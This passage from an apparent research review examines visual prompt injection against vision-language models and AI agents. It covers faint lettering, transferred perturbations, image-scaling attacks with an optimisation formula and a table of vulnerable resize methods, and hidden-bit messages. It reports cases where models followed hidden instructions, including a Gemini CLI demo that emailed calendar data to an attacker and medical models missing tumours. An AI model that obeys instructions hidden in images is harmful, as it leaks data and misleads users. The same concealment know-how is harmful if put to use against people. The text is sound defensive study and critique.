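The first five models are related. MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and BLIVA all reuse vision components from BLIP-2, so an attacker who has one of them already has much of the others. Qwen2.5-VL comes from a different family, and the attack seldom worked on it, even when the source was its direct predecessor, Qwen2-VL. With MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP as the source, the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL was between 2% and 8% for everyday scenes. A commercial model with an unknown encoder is more like Qwen2.5-VL in this test than BLIVA.

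The results also give little evidence that targeting the middle layers improves transfer. On one of the MiniGPT-4 models, the success rate was 90.2% for middle layers, 89.2% for early layers and 87.3% for late ones. The paper describes samples of 500 pictures, which would make every percentage a multiple of 0.2, but most of the published figures instead match fractions with a denominator of 102 or 103. With about 100 pictures, each rate would have a standard error of around 3 points, so the differences between layers may be due to chance.

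### Is faint text stronger or weaker than a transferred perturbation?

Zhu found that faint lettering steered a model far more often than transferred gradient attacks did. Ding and colleagues found that faint lettering did little by itself and that the perturbation did most of the work. Both used a budget of 16, so the two findings seem to contradict each other. The experiments differ in several other ways:

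| | Zhu | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | LLaVA-Next-72B, an open model | Four commercial models |
| Position of the lettering | The most uniform part of the picture, up to eight copies | The centre of the picture, one copy |
| User's request | Choose one of four breeds | Describe the picture, or answer a science question |
| Effect of the hidden text | The model picks a wrong option from the list | The model gives an answer that the user did not offer |
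| Surrogates | A smaller relative of the target, or the encoder they share | Three CLIP-type encoders |

The position of the lettering probably matters. The centre of a photograph usually contains the main subject, whose edges and texture obscure faint letters. Zhu's program searched for the plainest area instead. Several copies also give the model more chances to read the text.

Resolution may add to this. Li and colleagues reduced their photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, and Ding and colleagues say they used the same set-up. LLaVA-Next accepts images up to 672 × 672 pixels. At that size, a letter that fills the same share of the picture covers nine times as many pixels. If the photograph has that much detail, averaging over the letter reduces random texture by a further factor of three. Letter size alone was probably not the obstacle for CoTTA, however, because a 20-character sentence stretched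 across 224 pixels has about 11 pixels per character, and the models in the eye-chart tests could read characters of that size at full contrast.

The user's request also helped Zhu's lettering work. Hidden text gives a model that must choose between four breeds a reason to prefer one, whereas a model that must describe a photograph can ignore a faint sentence and still give a complete answer. Ding and colleagues observed that their lettering worked better when the user asked about text, which fits this explanation.

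The gradient attacks also differed. Zhu's perturbations did worse even though Zhu's surrogates were closer to the target than CLIP is to GPT-4o, so similarity between models cannot explain the gap. The difference probably comes from what each attack was designed to match. With the same budget and the same kind of surrogates, the success rate on GPT-4o ranged from 3% for Agent-Attack to 54% for CoTTA without its lettering. Zhu's comparison therefore shows only that lettering beat the gradient attacks in that test.

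So the two studies are compatible. Faint lettering can work well by itself when the background is plain and the hidden text fits the user's question, and a transferred perturbation can work when its target is a picture of the words. To confirm this, researchers could place Zhu's lettering on the pictures Ding and colleagues used and send them to the same commercial models, with and without the perturbation.

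## How can instructions appear only after an image is resized or decoded?

In an attack that exploits resizing, the full-size picture contains some scattered odd pixels, but the smaller copy contains lettering legible to any model that can read text. Unlike a transferred perturbation, the attack therefore does not depend on similarities between a surrogate model and the commercial model's vision encoder.

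### Why a few pixels can control the small copy

Software that shrinks a picture computes each new pixel from some of the old ones. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one old pixel and uses none of those around it. Area scaling averages all the old pixels that the new one replaces.

For example, suppose software will reduce a row of twelve grey values, all 200, to three. An attacker who wants the small row to be 20, 200, 20, with two nearly black pixels, changes only the first and ninth values to 20.

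| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Altered row | 20, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 20, 200, 200, 200 |
| Small row, copying every fourth value from the first | 20, 200, 20 |
| Small row, averaging each group of four | 155, 200, 155 |

Copying produces exactly the row the attacker wanted, while averaging produces only a quarter of the intended change. To get an average of 20, the attacker would have to lower the four values by 720 in total. No single value can fall by more than 200, so all four would have to become much darker, which would leave a dark bar in the original.

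Shrinking a full picture by copying every fourth pixel in both directions uses only one pixel in 16. A black letter in the small copy can therefore come from sparse dark specks in the original. Each speck in this example differs from its surroundings by 180 levels, far more than a perturbation budget of 16 allows, but the specks are hard to notice because there are few of them.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the attack against image classifiers in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). Their example, described in Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (2021), is a picture of sheep that becomes a wolf when software shrinks it. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the attacker's task as

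minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖∞ ≤ τ

Here *S* is the original picture, Δ the change to it, and *T* the small picture the attacker wants. The optimization minimizes the sum of the squared changes while keeping every value in the small copy within the tolerance τ of *T*. The formula does not include a model, so one altered picture can work on every system that shrinks pictures in the same way. If *T* is a picture of words, the attack becomes a prompt injection.

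### Which resizing methods are exposed

Most resizing methods slide a window across the picture and take a weighted average of the values inside it. Let β be the scaling ratio, meaning the old width divided by the new one, and σ the width of the window in pixels. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share of pixels that affect the small copy is at most

(σ / β)²

With a window 2 pixels wide and a ratio of 8, this is one pixel in 16. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three common software libraries and found these window widths:

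| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

If the scaling window has a fixed width, an attacker can supply a larger image so that a smaller share of its pixels affects the result. Except in nearest-neighbour scaling, Pillow widens its windows as the scaling ratio grows, so every pixel affects the result. The table describes versions from around 2019, and later ones may differ.

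The weights given to pixels in the scaling window matter as well as the window's width. A fixed bicubic window covers 16 pixels. In a common version of the formula, when the new pixel falls midway between old ones, the four nearest pixels have weights of about 0.32 each, while the other twelve have weights between −0.04 and 0.004. An attacker can therefore concentrate on the four nearest. Area scaling, by contrast, gives every pixel the same weight.

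Quiring and colleagues also showed altered pictures to 36 people. At ratios above 5, participants missed the hidden picture in most images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always noticed it in those made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

A service can lower the ratio by accepting larger images. For a photograph of 8,000 × 6,000 pixels, Claude's older size limits give a ratio of 6.3 and its current limits give 3.6. The lower ratio matters only if the service uses a vulnerable resizing method.

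Area scaling still leaves traces. If one pixel in 16 is darker by 180, the average drops by about 11. Such traces were too weak to make the classifier in the study classify the image as the attacker's target, although they sometimes caused other mistakes. A VLM that can read faint lettering might still read words that are only 11 darker than their background, and a test on a classifier could not show this.

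### Attacks on commercial products

In August 2025, a security company used image scaling for prompt injection against commercial products. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports successful attacks on six systems:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface (API)
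- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and an instruction appeared in the smaller copy. The model followed it, using Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. The researchers had used Zapier's default configuration, which approved all such actions without user confirmation, so the leak depended on that setting as well as on the model following text in a picture.

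The researchers first had to work out how each system resized images, so they sent it test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. In their bicubic scaling example, a dark area of the picture turned red in the smaller copy while the lettering stayed black, which made the words stand out.

The post shows that the attack worked on these products, but it gives no success rates and reports no response from Google or Genspark. Five of the six systems are Google's, so the list provides little evidence about other companies' models.

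*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates for a resizing attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20 images, but it is weak evidence for hidden instructions. The attack program starts with random noise and adjusts it according to the model's answers. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, while the results section gives 87% for one search method and 91% for another. Those last two figures are identical to the rates at which the model gave "unintended classifications or responses", so a success may have meant only that the answer changed. The simpler search needed 23.4 rounds on average but reportedly only 12.5 queries per trial, although each round requires at least one query. So few rounds of trial and error also seem unlikely to form legible words in pictures with 57 million colour values.

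### Letters that averaging reveals

Averaging weakens an attack that relies on a few pixels, but it can reveal large, soft letters beneath fine texture. In İncidelen and colleagues' experiment, models could read the shaded words only after shrinking the image removed the sharp contours. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a similar effect to hide instructions, by having an image generator draw scenes such as woven fabric or dense foliage around the shapes of the words.

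Suppose the texture varies randomly from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 40, and a broad letter raises the brightness by 20. Shrinking the picture from 512 to 64 pixels across combines about 64 old pixels into each new one. Simple averaging reduces the texture's standard deviation to 40/√64 = 5, while the inside of the letter keeps its shift of 20. The shift therefore grows from half the texture's standard deviation to four times it. Real textures are less random, so the gain is usually smaller.

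Zhao and colleagues tested 300 generated images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An image counted as a success if the model's answer revealed the instruction at a smaller size but not at 512 × 512 pixels.

| Smaller size | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The effect nearly disappeared at more realistic sizes. Zhao and colleagues describe 64 × 64 as a stress test, and Anthropic's limits, for instance, would leave a 512-pixel image unchanged. The researchers also asked the model what text it could see, so these rates measure whether it read the text, not whether it obeyed. When they placed the images in web pages used by AI agents, an agent acted as the attacker wanted in only about 4% of cases.

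### Showing the user the resized image

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If the software must shrink a picture, it should show the user the version the model will receive. A resizing attack relies on the user not seeing that version, so showing it would reveal any clear lettering it contains. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original instead, and Gemini CLI displayed no picture.

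The preview has to show the image after the last resizing step, because any resizing after the previewed version could reveal new lettering. It does not help when an agent fetches an image while nobody is watching. Even when someone checks the preview, faint lettering or an optimised perturbation can be hard to notice in the small copy.

Software can also repair the picture before shrinking it. Quiring and colleagues identify the pixels that the resizing method will use and replace each with the median of the surrounding pixels that it won't use. In the row of twelve values, this turns both 20s back into 200. To control a median, an attacker must change about half the pixels in the area, which tends to be visible. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that this filtering degrades the picture, and proposes detecting altered pictures instead. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) describes how adversarial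 examples that exploit scaling can get past the filters, but those examples aim to cause wrong labels and do not have to produce readable words.

Filtering individual pixels is unlikely to remove the broad letters that Zhao and colleagues used. Their detector, ScaleGuard, checks whether an image's content stays consistent across sizes. It lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% for images made with knowledge of the defence. It rejected none of the clean images in the test. The researchers tested only one round of adaptation, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

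### Messages in the lowest bit

Resizing can turn a hidden pattern into letters, but other messages are stored in an image's colour values and never appear as letters in the picture. A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, or bits, so 200 is 11001000 and 201 is 11001001. A program can store one bit of a message in the last digit of each value, which changes the value by at most 1. At eight bits per character, a 60-character instruction takes up 480 colour values, or 160 pixels with three values each. *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this technique to keep a harmful request out of the written prompt.

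To recover the message, a program must collect the last digits in the right order and convert them into characters. A vision encoder does not do this, and the message affects its weighted sums about as much as very faint random noise would. Averaging usually destroys the message before it reaches the encoder. For example, the values 200, 201, 200 and 200 average to 200.25, which the software rounds to 200. Saving the picture as a JPEG also tends to change colour values by more than 1.

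Even if the image reaches the encoder intact, changing each pixel value by at most 1 gives an attacker little influence over the model. Bailey and colleagues had LLaVA's weights and optimised every pixel, but within that limit they never made the model produce their exact sentence or leak the user's request. A message hidden in the lowest bits also changes values by at most 1, but without optimising those changes to affect the model.

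The hidden message can reach the language model as ordinary text if the assistant has a tool, such as one for running code, that extracts the bits. But the hidden message cannot start this process by itself, so something else must first tell the assistant to decode the picture.

### Did Pathade's messages reach the models?

Pathade (2025) claims in *Invisible Injections* that VLMs can extract and follow hidden messages without a decoding tool. The study reports an overall success rate of 24.3% across eight models, including GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaVA. The rate was 18.9% for messages stored in the lowest bits of pixel values, 22.7% for messages in the frequency components that JPEG compression uses, and 31.8% for messages embedded by a neural network.

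The paper presents extraction by the vision encoder as a hypothesis and does not test it directly, for instance by asking a model to repeat the hidden text. Several of its results also make the hypothesis hard to believe:

- **Missing key:** the lowest-bit method scatters the message across the picture in an order that depends on a secret key. The model does not have the key and so could not put the bits in order.
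- **Survival of noise:** random noise with a standard deviation of one level flips about half of the lowest bits, which erases the message. Yet after three rounds of compression, noise and scaling, the lowest-bit method still had a success rate of 11.2%.
- **Weak visible text:** plainly visible text succeeded in only 8.2% of cases, less than half the rate for lowest-bit messages. Nagaraja and colleagues found the opposite tendency: making text more visible made injection more reliable.
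- **Models that read poorly:** MiniGPT-4 had the highest success rate, 36.8%, although Zhang and colleagues found that it could not read even black text on white.

The neural method has a more plausible explanation. Pathade says its training used features of the target model, so the network may have produced an optimised perturbation, which can steer a model without containing a message for it to decode. That could explain the successes on open models, but it would require access to their internals, which the paper says the attacker does not need.

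The success criterion may also have inflated the rates. It relied on similarity scores and keywords, and the lowest of its three levels was a "subtle influence detectable through careful analysis". Harmless control prompts produced only 2.1% false positives, which is evidence against pure chance, but the paper does not explain how it scored the controls.

Two other claims in the paper conflict with its own numbers. It describes combining all three methods as an improvement on each one, but the combined rate of 24.3% is below the neural method's 31.8%. It also says that people could not distinguish altered pictures from originals better than chance, but they were right 54.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance.

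Nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction. The paper includes no sample answers or link to code, so another team would have to rebuild the method from its description. A useful test would compare each hidden instruction with the same bits in scrambled order. If both versions changed the model's answers equally often, the instruction's meaning could not be the cause.

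## How invisible are these changes to people?

In Pathade's study, people told altered pictures from originals only slightly more often than chance would predict. Few hidden instructions are that hard to see. Researchers call them imperceptible, invisible or stealthy, and these words can mean three different things:

- **Below the threshold of vision:** people cannot detect the change even with the original beside it.
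- **Visible but unnoticed:** people can see the change if they look for it, but overlook it in ordinary use.
- **Noticed but not understood:** people see specks or a faint grain and take them for dirt or heavy compression.

It may be enough for an attacker that people can't see a change, overlook it or misunderstand it, but each claim needs its own experiment. To show that a change is below the threshold of perception, researchers must ask people to compare the picture with the original. To show that people overlook a visible change, they must present the picture without warning people about the change, then ask what they saw. To show that people misunderstand it, they must ask what the marks are.

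### From colour values to contrast

What people see depends on the light leaving the screen, which is not proportional to the colour value. Under sRGB, the standard that most screens and image files follow, a grey with value *v* (above 10) gives off this fraction of the light of white:

*L* = ((*v*/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

For mid-grey, 128, the result is 0.216, so it gives off about a fifth of the light of white and not half. Raising the value by 8 gives 0.246. The contrast of a letter is the difference divided by the background:

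(0.246 − 0.216) / 0.216 ≈ 14%

The same shift produces very different contrasts on other backgrounds.

| Background | Shift of 8 | Shift of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark grey (37), lighter letters | 42% | 92% |
| Mid-grey (128), lighter letters | 14% | 29% |
| White (255), darker letters | 7% | 14% |

On the Pelli–Robson chart, an eye test whose large letters get steadily paler, healthy young adults can typically read letters with a contrast of 1% to 2%. On mid-grey, that is a difference of about one brightness level. Large letters 8 levels brighter than a plain grey wall therefore have roughly ten times the contrast a person needs to read them, though they may still go unnoticed.

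In the example from Nagaraja and colleagues, a letter 20 levels lighter than its dark grey patch gives off more than twice as much light as the patch, a contrast of about 120%. Room light reflected by the screen adds equally to both, which lowers the contrast. If the reflection is 1% as bright as the screen's white, the contrast falls to about 80%. In strong daylight, the reflection might reach 20% of white, which would halve the 14% contrast in the mid-grey example to 7%.

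Small letters need much more contrast than large ones to be readable. A phone might show a photograph 4,000 pixels wide on a screen 1,200 pixels wide, which shrinks a 20-pixel letter to 6 pixels. On a screen with 460 pixels to the inch, held 30 centimetres from the eye, that letter is smaller than those on the 20/20 line of an eye chart. Most people could not read it without zooming in, even if it were black on white.

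### What people noticed in photographs

Photographs have texture, which makes faint changes harder to see than they would be on an eye chart. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how large a change must be before people notice it. Participants saw a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. The researchers kept the results of the 42 out of 68 participants who passed attention checks.

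| Change | Picture | Median shift when just noticeable |
|---|---|---|
| All values in a box of 8 × 12 pixels | Cat | 35 levels |
| All values in a box of 101 × 101 pixels | Cat | 12 levels |
| All values in a box of 101 × 101 pixels | Panda | 6 levels |
| All values in the whole picture | Panda | 9.5 levels |
| 288 red values at random positions | Cat | 62 levels |
| 288 red values around the eyes | Cat | 37 levels |

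The small box is about the size of one letter, and half the participants did not notice it until its values had shifted by 35. A line of text covers more area, so people would probably notice it at a smaller shift. Participants also noticed smaller shifts around the cat's eyes, where people tend to look.

In the panda picture, people noticed the large box before they noticed the same kind of change across the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suggest that the animal's black and white fur made the edge of the box stand out. This matters for faint lettering because letters have edges too, but the boxes are an imperfect model of it. The program made the boxed area greyer by raising values below 128 and lowering the rest, whereas faint lettering usually shifts all its pixels in one direction.

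The study also tested noise from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step relative of PGD that moves every colour value up or down by the same amount. On the panda, the median total change at which people noticed the noise was 1,068,581 levels, or about 4 levels for each of the picture's 268,203 colour values. CoTTA allows changes of up to 16 levels per value, and Zhang and colleagues allow up to 32 in their main experiments. Their perturbations don't have to change every value by the maximum and may have a different texture, but limits of 16 or 32 don't guarantee that people won't notice the changes.

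These participants knew a change was coming, saw it grow in place and could go back to the original. Someone who receives a single picture has none of these advantages. Four levels is therefore an estimate of where such noise first becomes visible, and a user might not notice it until it is much stronger.

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) suggests that people find hidden words more often when told to look for them. Its images contain words formed by objects, scene composition or differences in brightness. The researchers showed social-media posts with these images to 114 people without mentioning hidden words, and the participants recognised the harmful posts in about 64% to 89% of cases, depending on the kind of camouflage and the measure. Four other people, whom the researchers told to look for words, found them in 96% to 98% of cases. The warning may not explain the whole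 difference, because the two groups had different tasks. The words were not faint, and the camouflage resembles the woven fabric and foliage that Zhao and colleagues used. The results suggest that many users would notice this kind of camouflage without help.

### Why the perturbation budget is a poor measure of visibility

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, made two sets of altered images that fooled an image classifier. In both sets, no colour value changed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255 (the L∞ bound). They tried to keep the first set looking like the original pictures and to make the second look different. People named the object correctly in 91% of the unaltered pictures, 79% of the first set and 36% of the second.

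The researchers asked participants what each 32 × 32 pixel thumbnail showed, not whether it looked altered. A participant could see heavy noise and still recognise a horse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about where changes become visible, but it shows that two images within the same bound can look very different to people.

A changed image can also exceed the bound and still look much like the original. For example, rotating or shifting a picture slightly can change some pixel values by more than 220 levels. Sharif and colleagues conclude that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

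The L∞ norm is an imperfect measure of visibility, partly because it treats all three colours alike. Raising red, green and blue together by 16 on mid-grey gives a brightness contrast of 29%. Raising only green by 16 gives 21%, and raising only blue gives 2%, although the norm is 16 in all three cases. The norm also doesn't depend on what surrounds each pixel.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes account of the surroundings. It compares two images window by window, and in its usual form the score for a window is

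[(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of each window, σ is its standard deviation, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures how much the two windows vary together. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by very small numbers. A score of 1 means the windows are identical.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 lowers the score to about 0.52 in a smooth window, where pixel values have a standard deviation of 5. In a rough window, where they have a standard deviation of 40, the score only drops to 0.97. People also find noise harder to see in textured areas.

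SSIM scores also don't always match how similar two images look to people. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly shifted copy, but 0.89 between pictures of two different animals. When they added noise to the first of those two pictures, the noisy copy scored 0.77 against the original, which means SSIM rated it as less similar than the picture of the other animal.

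Perceptual colour distance is a better measure of colour changes, though it doesn't measure changes in shape. It places colours in a space with one axis for lightness and two for hue, arranged so that equal distances look roughly equally different. By a common rule of thumb, the smallest difference people notice between large patches side by side is a distance of about 2 in the 1976 version of the formula. Shifting the red, green and blue values of mid-grey by 8 gives a distance of 3.1, and shifting them by 16 gives 6.2. Raising only blue by 16 gives about 9, even though the brightness hardly changes. People would see that difference between two large patches but would struggle to read thin letters in it, because the eye resolves fine detail mainly through brightness.

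A third measure, LPIPS, compares how a neural network represents two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested it against human judgements. Participants saw two images for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them, and said whether they were the same. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with how often people saw a difference (*r* = 0.94).

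Sen and colleagues, by contrast, found that distances inside a neural network matched human judgement poorly. They used only the network's last hidden layer, which mainly represents what the picture shows, and adversarial noise is designed to disturb that representation. LPIPS also uses earlier layers, which respond to edges and local texture, and this probably explains why it matched human judgement better. Neither study tested hidden lettering.

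In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) also report that these norms do not correlate with human judgement. They published a database of people's ratings of adversarial images and used it to compare fifteen other measures.

### How similar are self-interpreting images to the originals?

Zhang and colleagues compared clean images with images altered at a budget of 32, using SSIM and the target model's vision encoder. The table gives their averages for MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, in that order.

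| Compared with the clean image | SSIM | Similarity of encoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentations | 0.38 / 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.69 / 0.41 / 0.43 |
| Image with a meta-instruction | 0.35 / 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.58 / 0.34 / 0.27 |
| Image from a jailbreak method | 0.17 / 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.31 / 0.16 |
| Unrelated image | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.23 / 0.18 |

Augmentations are routine edits that developers use to vary their training data. Here they included compression, blur, colour changes, mirroring and changes of perspective. Mirroring a picture moves almost every edge, which SSIM penalises heavily, and anyone who compares a mirrored photograph with the original can see the difference. The closeness of 0.35 to 0.38 therefore doesn't show that the changes are invisible. The researchers use the comparison to make the more modest claim that the picture keeps its content.

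The jailbreak images had the same budget of 32 but only about half the SSIM, so one bound again allowed very different changes. On MiniGPT-4, the similarity between the encoder's vectors for the meta-instruction images and the originals was closer to the score for unrelated images than to the score for augmentations. This is expected, because the perturbation works by changing the encoder's output.

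Halving the budget from 32 to 16 cut positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%. It is unclear how much of an effect remained, because the paper gives two different rates of positive answers without an attack, 8% in this experiment and 18% in the main one. At the smaller budget, the image therefore added between 8 and 18 percentage points.

The researchers also tried limiting the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. This caps the total change but lets some values change much more than others. Positive answers reached 25% at an L2 limit of 6, 40% at 12 and 83% at 24. If the limit applies to images of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 24 is about the most that an L∞ budget of 16 allows, yet the success rate was 83% with the L2 limit and 26% with the L∞ budget. Letting the program concentrate its changes apparently made them far more effective,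 although the gain was smaller for negative answers (35% against 27%).

Zhang and colleagues say that an L2 change of 6 is less noticeable than an L∞ change of 16, citing Sharif and colleagues. But Sharif's team tested an L∞ change of about 25, on images of only 32 × 32 pixels. An L2 norm of 6 means a typical change of 28 levels per value at that size, but only about 4 at 224 × 224 pixels. The claim may well be right, but it cannot be confirmed from results on such small images.

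### Which studies tested people?

| Study | Change | Evidence about viewers | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathade | Hidden messages, including in the lowest bits | People identified altered pictures correctly 54.2% of the time | Close to the threshold of vision |
| Quiring and colleagues | Scattered pixels that emerge on resizing | 36 people, who missed most hidden pictures at high scaling ratios | Visible but unnoticed |
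| Zhu | Lettering shifted by 8, 16 or 32 | One example picture, at a shift of 8 | Visible but unnoticed, untested |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Lettering up to 20 levels from the background, sometimes slightly more | The researchers' own description | Visible but unnoticed, untested |
| Ding and colleagues | Lettering and perturbation within 16 | The budget itself | Visible but unnoticed, untested |
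| Zhang and colleagues | Perturbation within 16 or 32 | Similarity scores | Noticed but not understood, untested |

The last column is a judgement based on the size of the changes. Zhu writes that the text in the example is "really hard to notice", which may be true of that photograph. But no comparable example shows a shift of 32, the setting with the highest success rate. On plain mid-grey, that shift gives a contrast of about 62%.

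Quiring's experiment is the most useful of these for judging concealment because it tested people on the attack itself. However, it hid pictures meant for a classifier rather than text.

### Concealment against success

Faint lettering works better when it is easier to see. Zhu's best success rate doubled when the shift increased from 8 to 32. In Nagaraja's tests, the colouring method that hid text best was also the least successful. Nagaraja and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between hiding the text from people and making the attack reliable.

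The choice of background is also a compromise, because a plain wall or sky makes pale letters easier for both the model and people to read, while texture hides them from both. An attacker gains most where the model and the viewer differ in what they can detect, for instance when the model receives an image at full resolution and the person sees a small copy on a phone.

A better search or a better choice of pixels can make an optimised perturbation more effective without making it more visible. With access to the target model's weights, Bailey and colleagues made it produce their exact sentence 94% of the time at a perturbation budget of 4, close to the level at which Sen's participants noticed FGSM noise. Transfer attacks use larger budgets partly because the attacker doesn't have those weights.

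Resizing attacks largely avoid the trade-off between hiding text from people and keeping it legible to the model, because the viewer sees the original image while the model receives a smaller copy. Raising the scaling ratio makes the specks in the original sparser and leaves the letters in the copy as clear as before.

All these comparisons use the size of the change as a stand-in for visibility. None of the studies of faint lettering or optimised perturbations measured, at the same settings, both how often people notice the change and how often a model obeys the hidden instruction. A team could measure both by showing the same images to a VLM and to people who expect nothing unusual, then plotting one rate against the other.

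### Can the user tell from the answer?

Even when the changes to an image are invisible, the model's output can reveal the attack. Nagaraja's attack made GPT-4-turbo print a fixed string unrelated to the photograph, so anyone who had asked for a description would know something was wrong. Zhu's attack was less conspicuous. In one example, the model called a Wheaten Terrier a Samoyed. A dog breeder would notice the error, but people who ask a model to identify a breed usually don't know the answer.

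Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer meets the attacker's goal and also properly responds to the user's question about the image. To check whether the models still recognised what the altered images showed, they asked each model whether the correct label described the image. The answer was yes for 96% of altered images and 100% of clean ones with LLaVA, 83% and 93% with InstructBLIP, and 67% and 69% with MiniGPT-4. For the jailbreak images, it was yes at most 30% of the time with any of the three models.

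Relevance and success were measured separately, but the two figures together give a minimum for the share of answers that were both relevant and positive. On MiniGPT-4, 44% of answers were positive as intended, and about 96% of answers to images with a tone instruction were relevant. Even if every irrelevant answer was positive, at least about 40% of answers were both.

However, a relevant answer can still reveal the manipulation. When the goal was to make the model reply in a particular language, ChatGPT judged at least 95% of the answers relevant, but someone who asks in English and gets a reply in Spanish will notice. An advertisement at the end of an otherwise good answer is also conspicuous. A slightly optimistic reading of a stock chart is much harder to recognise as manipulation, because the model might have given the same reading of the unaltered chart. To detect it, the user would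 need the model's answer for the clean image, and most users have only the altered image.

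## What harm has been demonstrated in products and AI agents?

A false reading of a stock chart does harm only if someone acts on it. An AI agent, a model connected to tools such as a browser or a command line, can take the action itself. According to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), an injection into a chatbot produces harmful text, but an injection into a coding assistant can make it run commands that steal passwords or change the files that control who may log in.

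Agents also collect much of their own material. People have usually looked at a photograph before they upload it to a chatbot, but an agent working through a shop or a software project opens pictures that its user may never see. An attacker who can put a picture there may not need to make its lettering faint.

### Cancer images

In medicine, a person normally still makes the decision, so the danger is that a false answer misleads them. In an oncology experiment, Clusmann and colleagues measured how often four models missed a tumour.

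| Model | No attack | All attacks pooled | From high-contrast to low-contrast text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 69% to 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 58% to 33% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | Little difference |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | Little difference |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed about twice as many tumours with low-contrast text in the image as with no attack. Tiny text impaired GPT-4o and Reka Core about as much as large text did. For the Claude models, the paper reports a weaker effect only for low-contrast text.

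The faint letters were dark grey on near-black, a difference of 17 levels. The researchers chose these colours because radiology images usually have a black background. Under the sRGB formula, the letters emit nearly five times as much light as the background, but both are so dark that room light strongly affects the contrast. If the screen reflects room light equal to 1% of its white level, the contrast is about 57%. At 5%, it is about 13%. Radiologists often work in dim rooms, where the text would be easier to see. Clusmann and colleagues say observers would not readily notice it, but they describe no test with viewers.

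They also tried putting the instruction in a separate picture sent just before the medical one, which did less harm overall. They suggest this is because the model tends to write the instruction out when it describes the first picture, which gives its safety training a second chance to take effect.

The pooled attack success rate ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for stained tissue. These variations mean little with only three patients for each kind of image, and only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant.

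An attacker would need a way into the hospital's data. Clusmann and colleagues mention discs and servers that bring in scans from outside clinics, and malicious browser extensions that change what a doctor sends to the model. Such an extension could alter the typed question instead, so hidden text adds the most danger when the attacker can supply only a picture.

### A seller's photograph

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) had already tested nearly invisible image changes on agents that click and type, in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. They wrote 200 tasks set on a classified-ads site, a shop and a Reddit-style forum. The attacker was an ordinary seller or poster who could change a single picture by up to 16 levels per colour value. That picture covered less than 5% of the screenshot the agent received. Some attacks were meant to make the agent get a product detail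 wrong, such as price or colour, and others to make it add an item to the basket or post a comment.

The most successful attack targeted a captioner rather than the main model's vision. A captioner is a second, smaller model that some agents used to describe each picture in words. Its weights were public, so the researchers could use PGD to make it write a description they chose. This worked for 92% of the pictures, and the main model then received the false description as text.

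The agent reached the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o and 67% with GPT-4V. If every success came through a false caption, GPT-4o acted on about a third of the false captions and GPT-4V on nearly three quarters. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give untrusted input lower priority.

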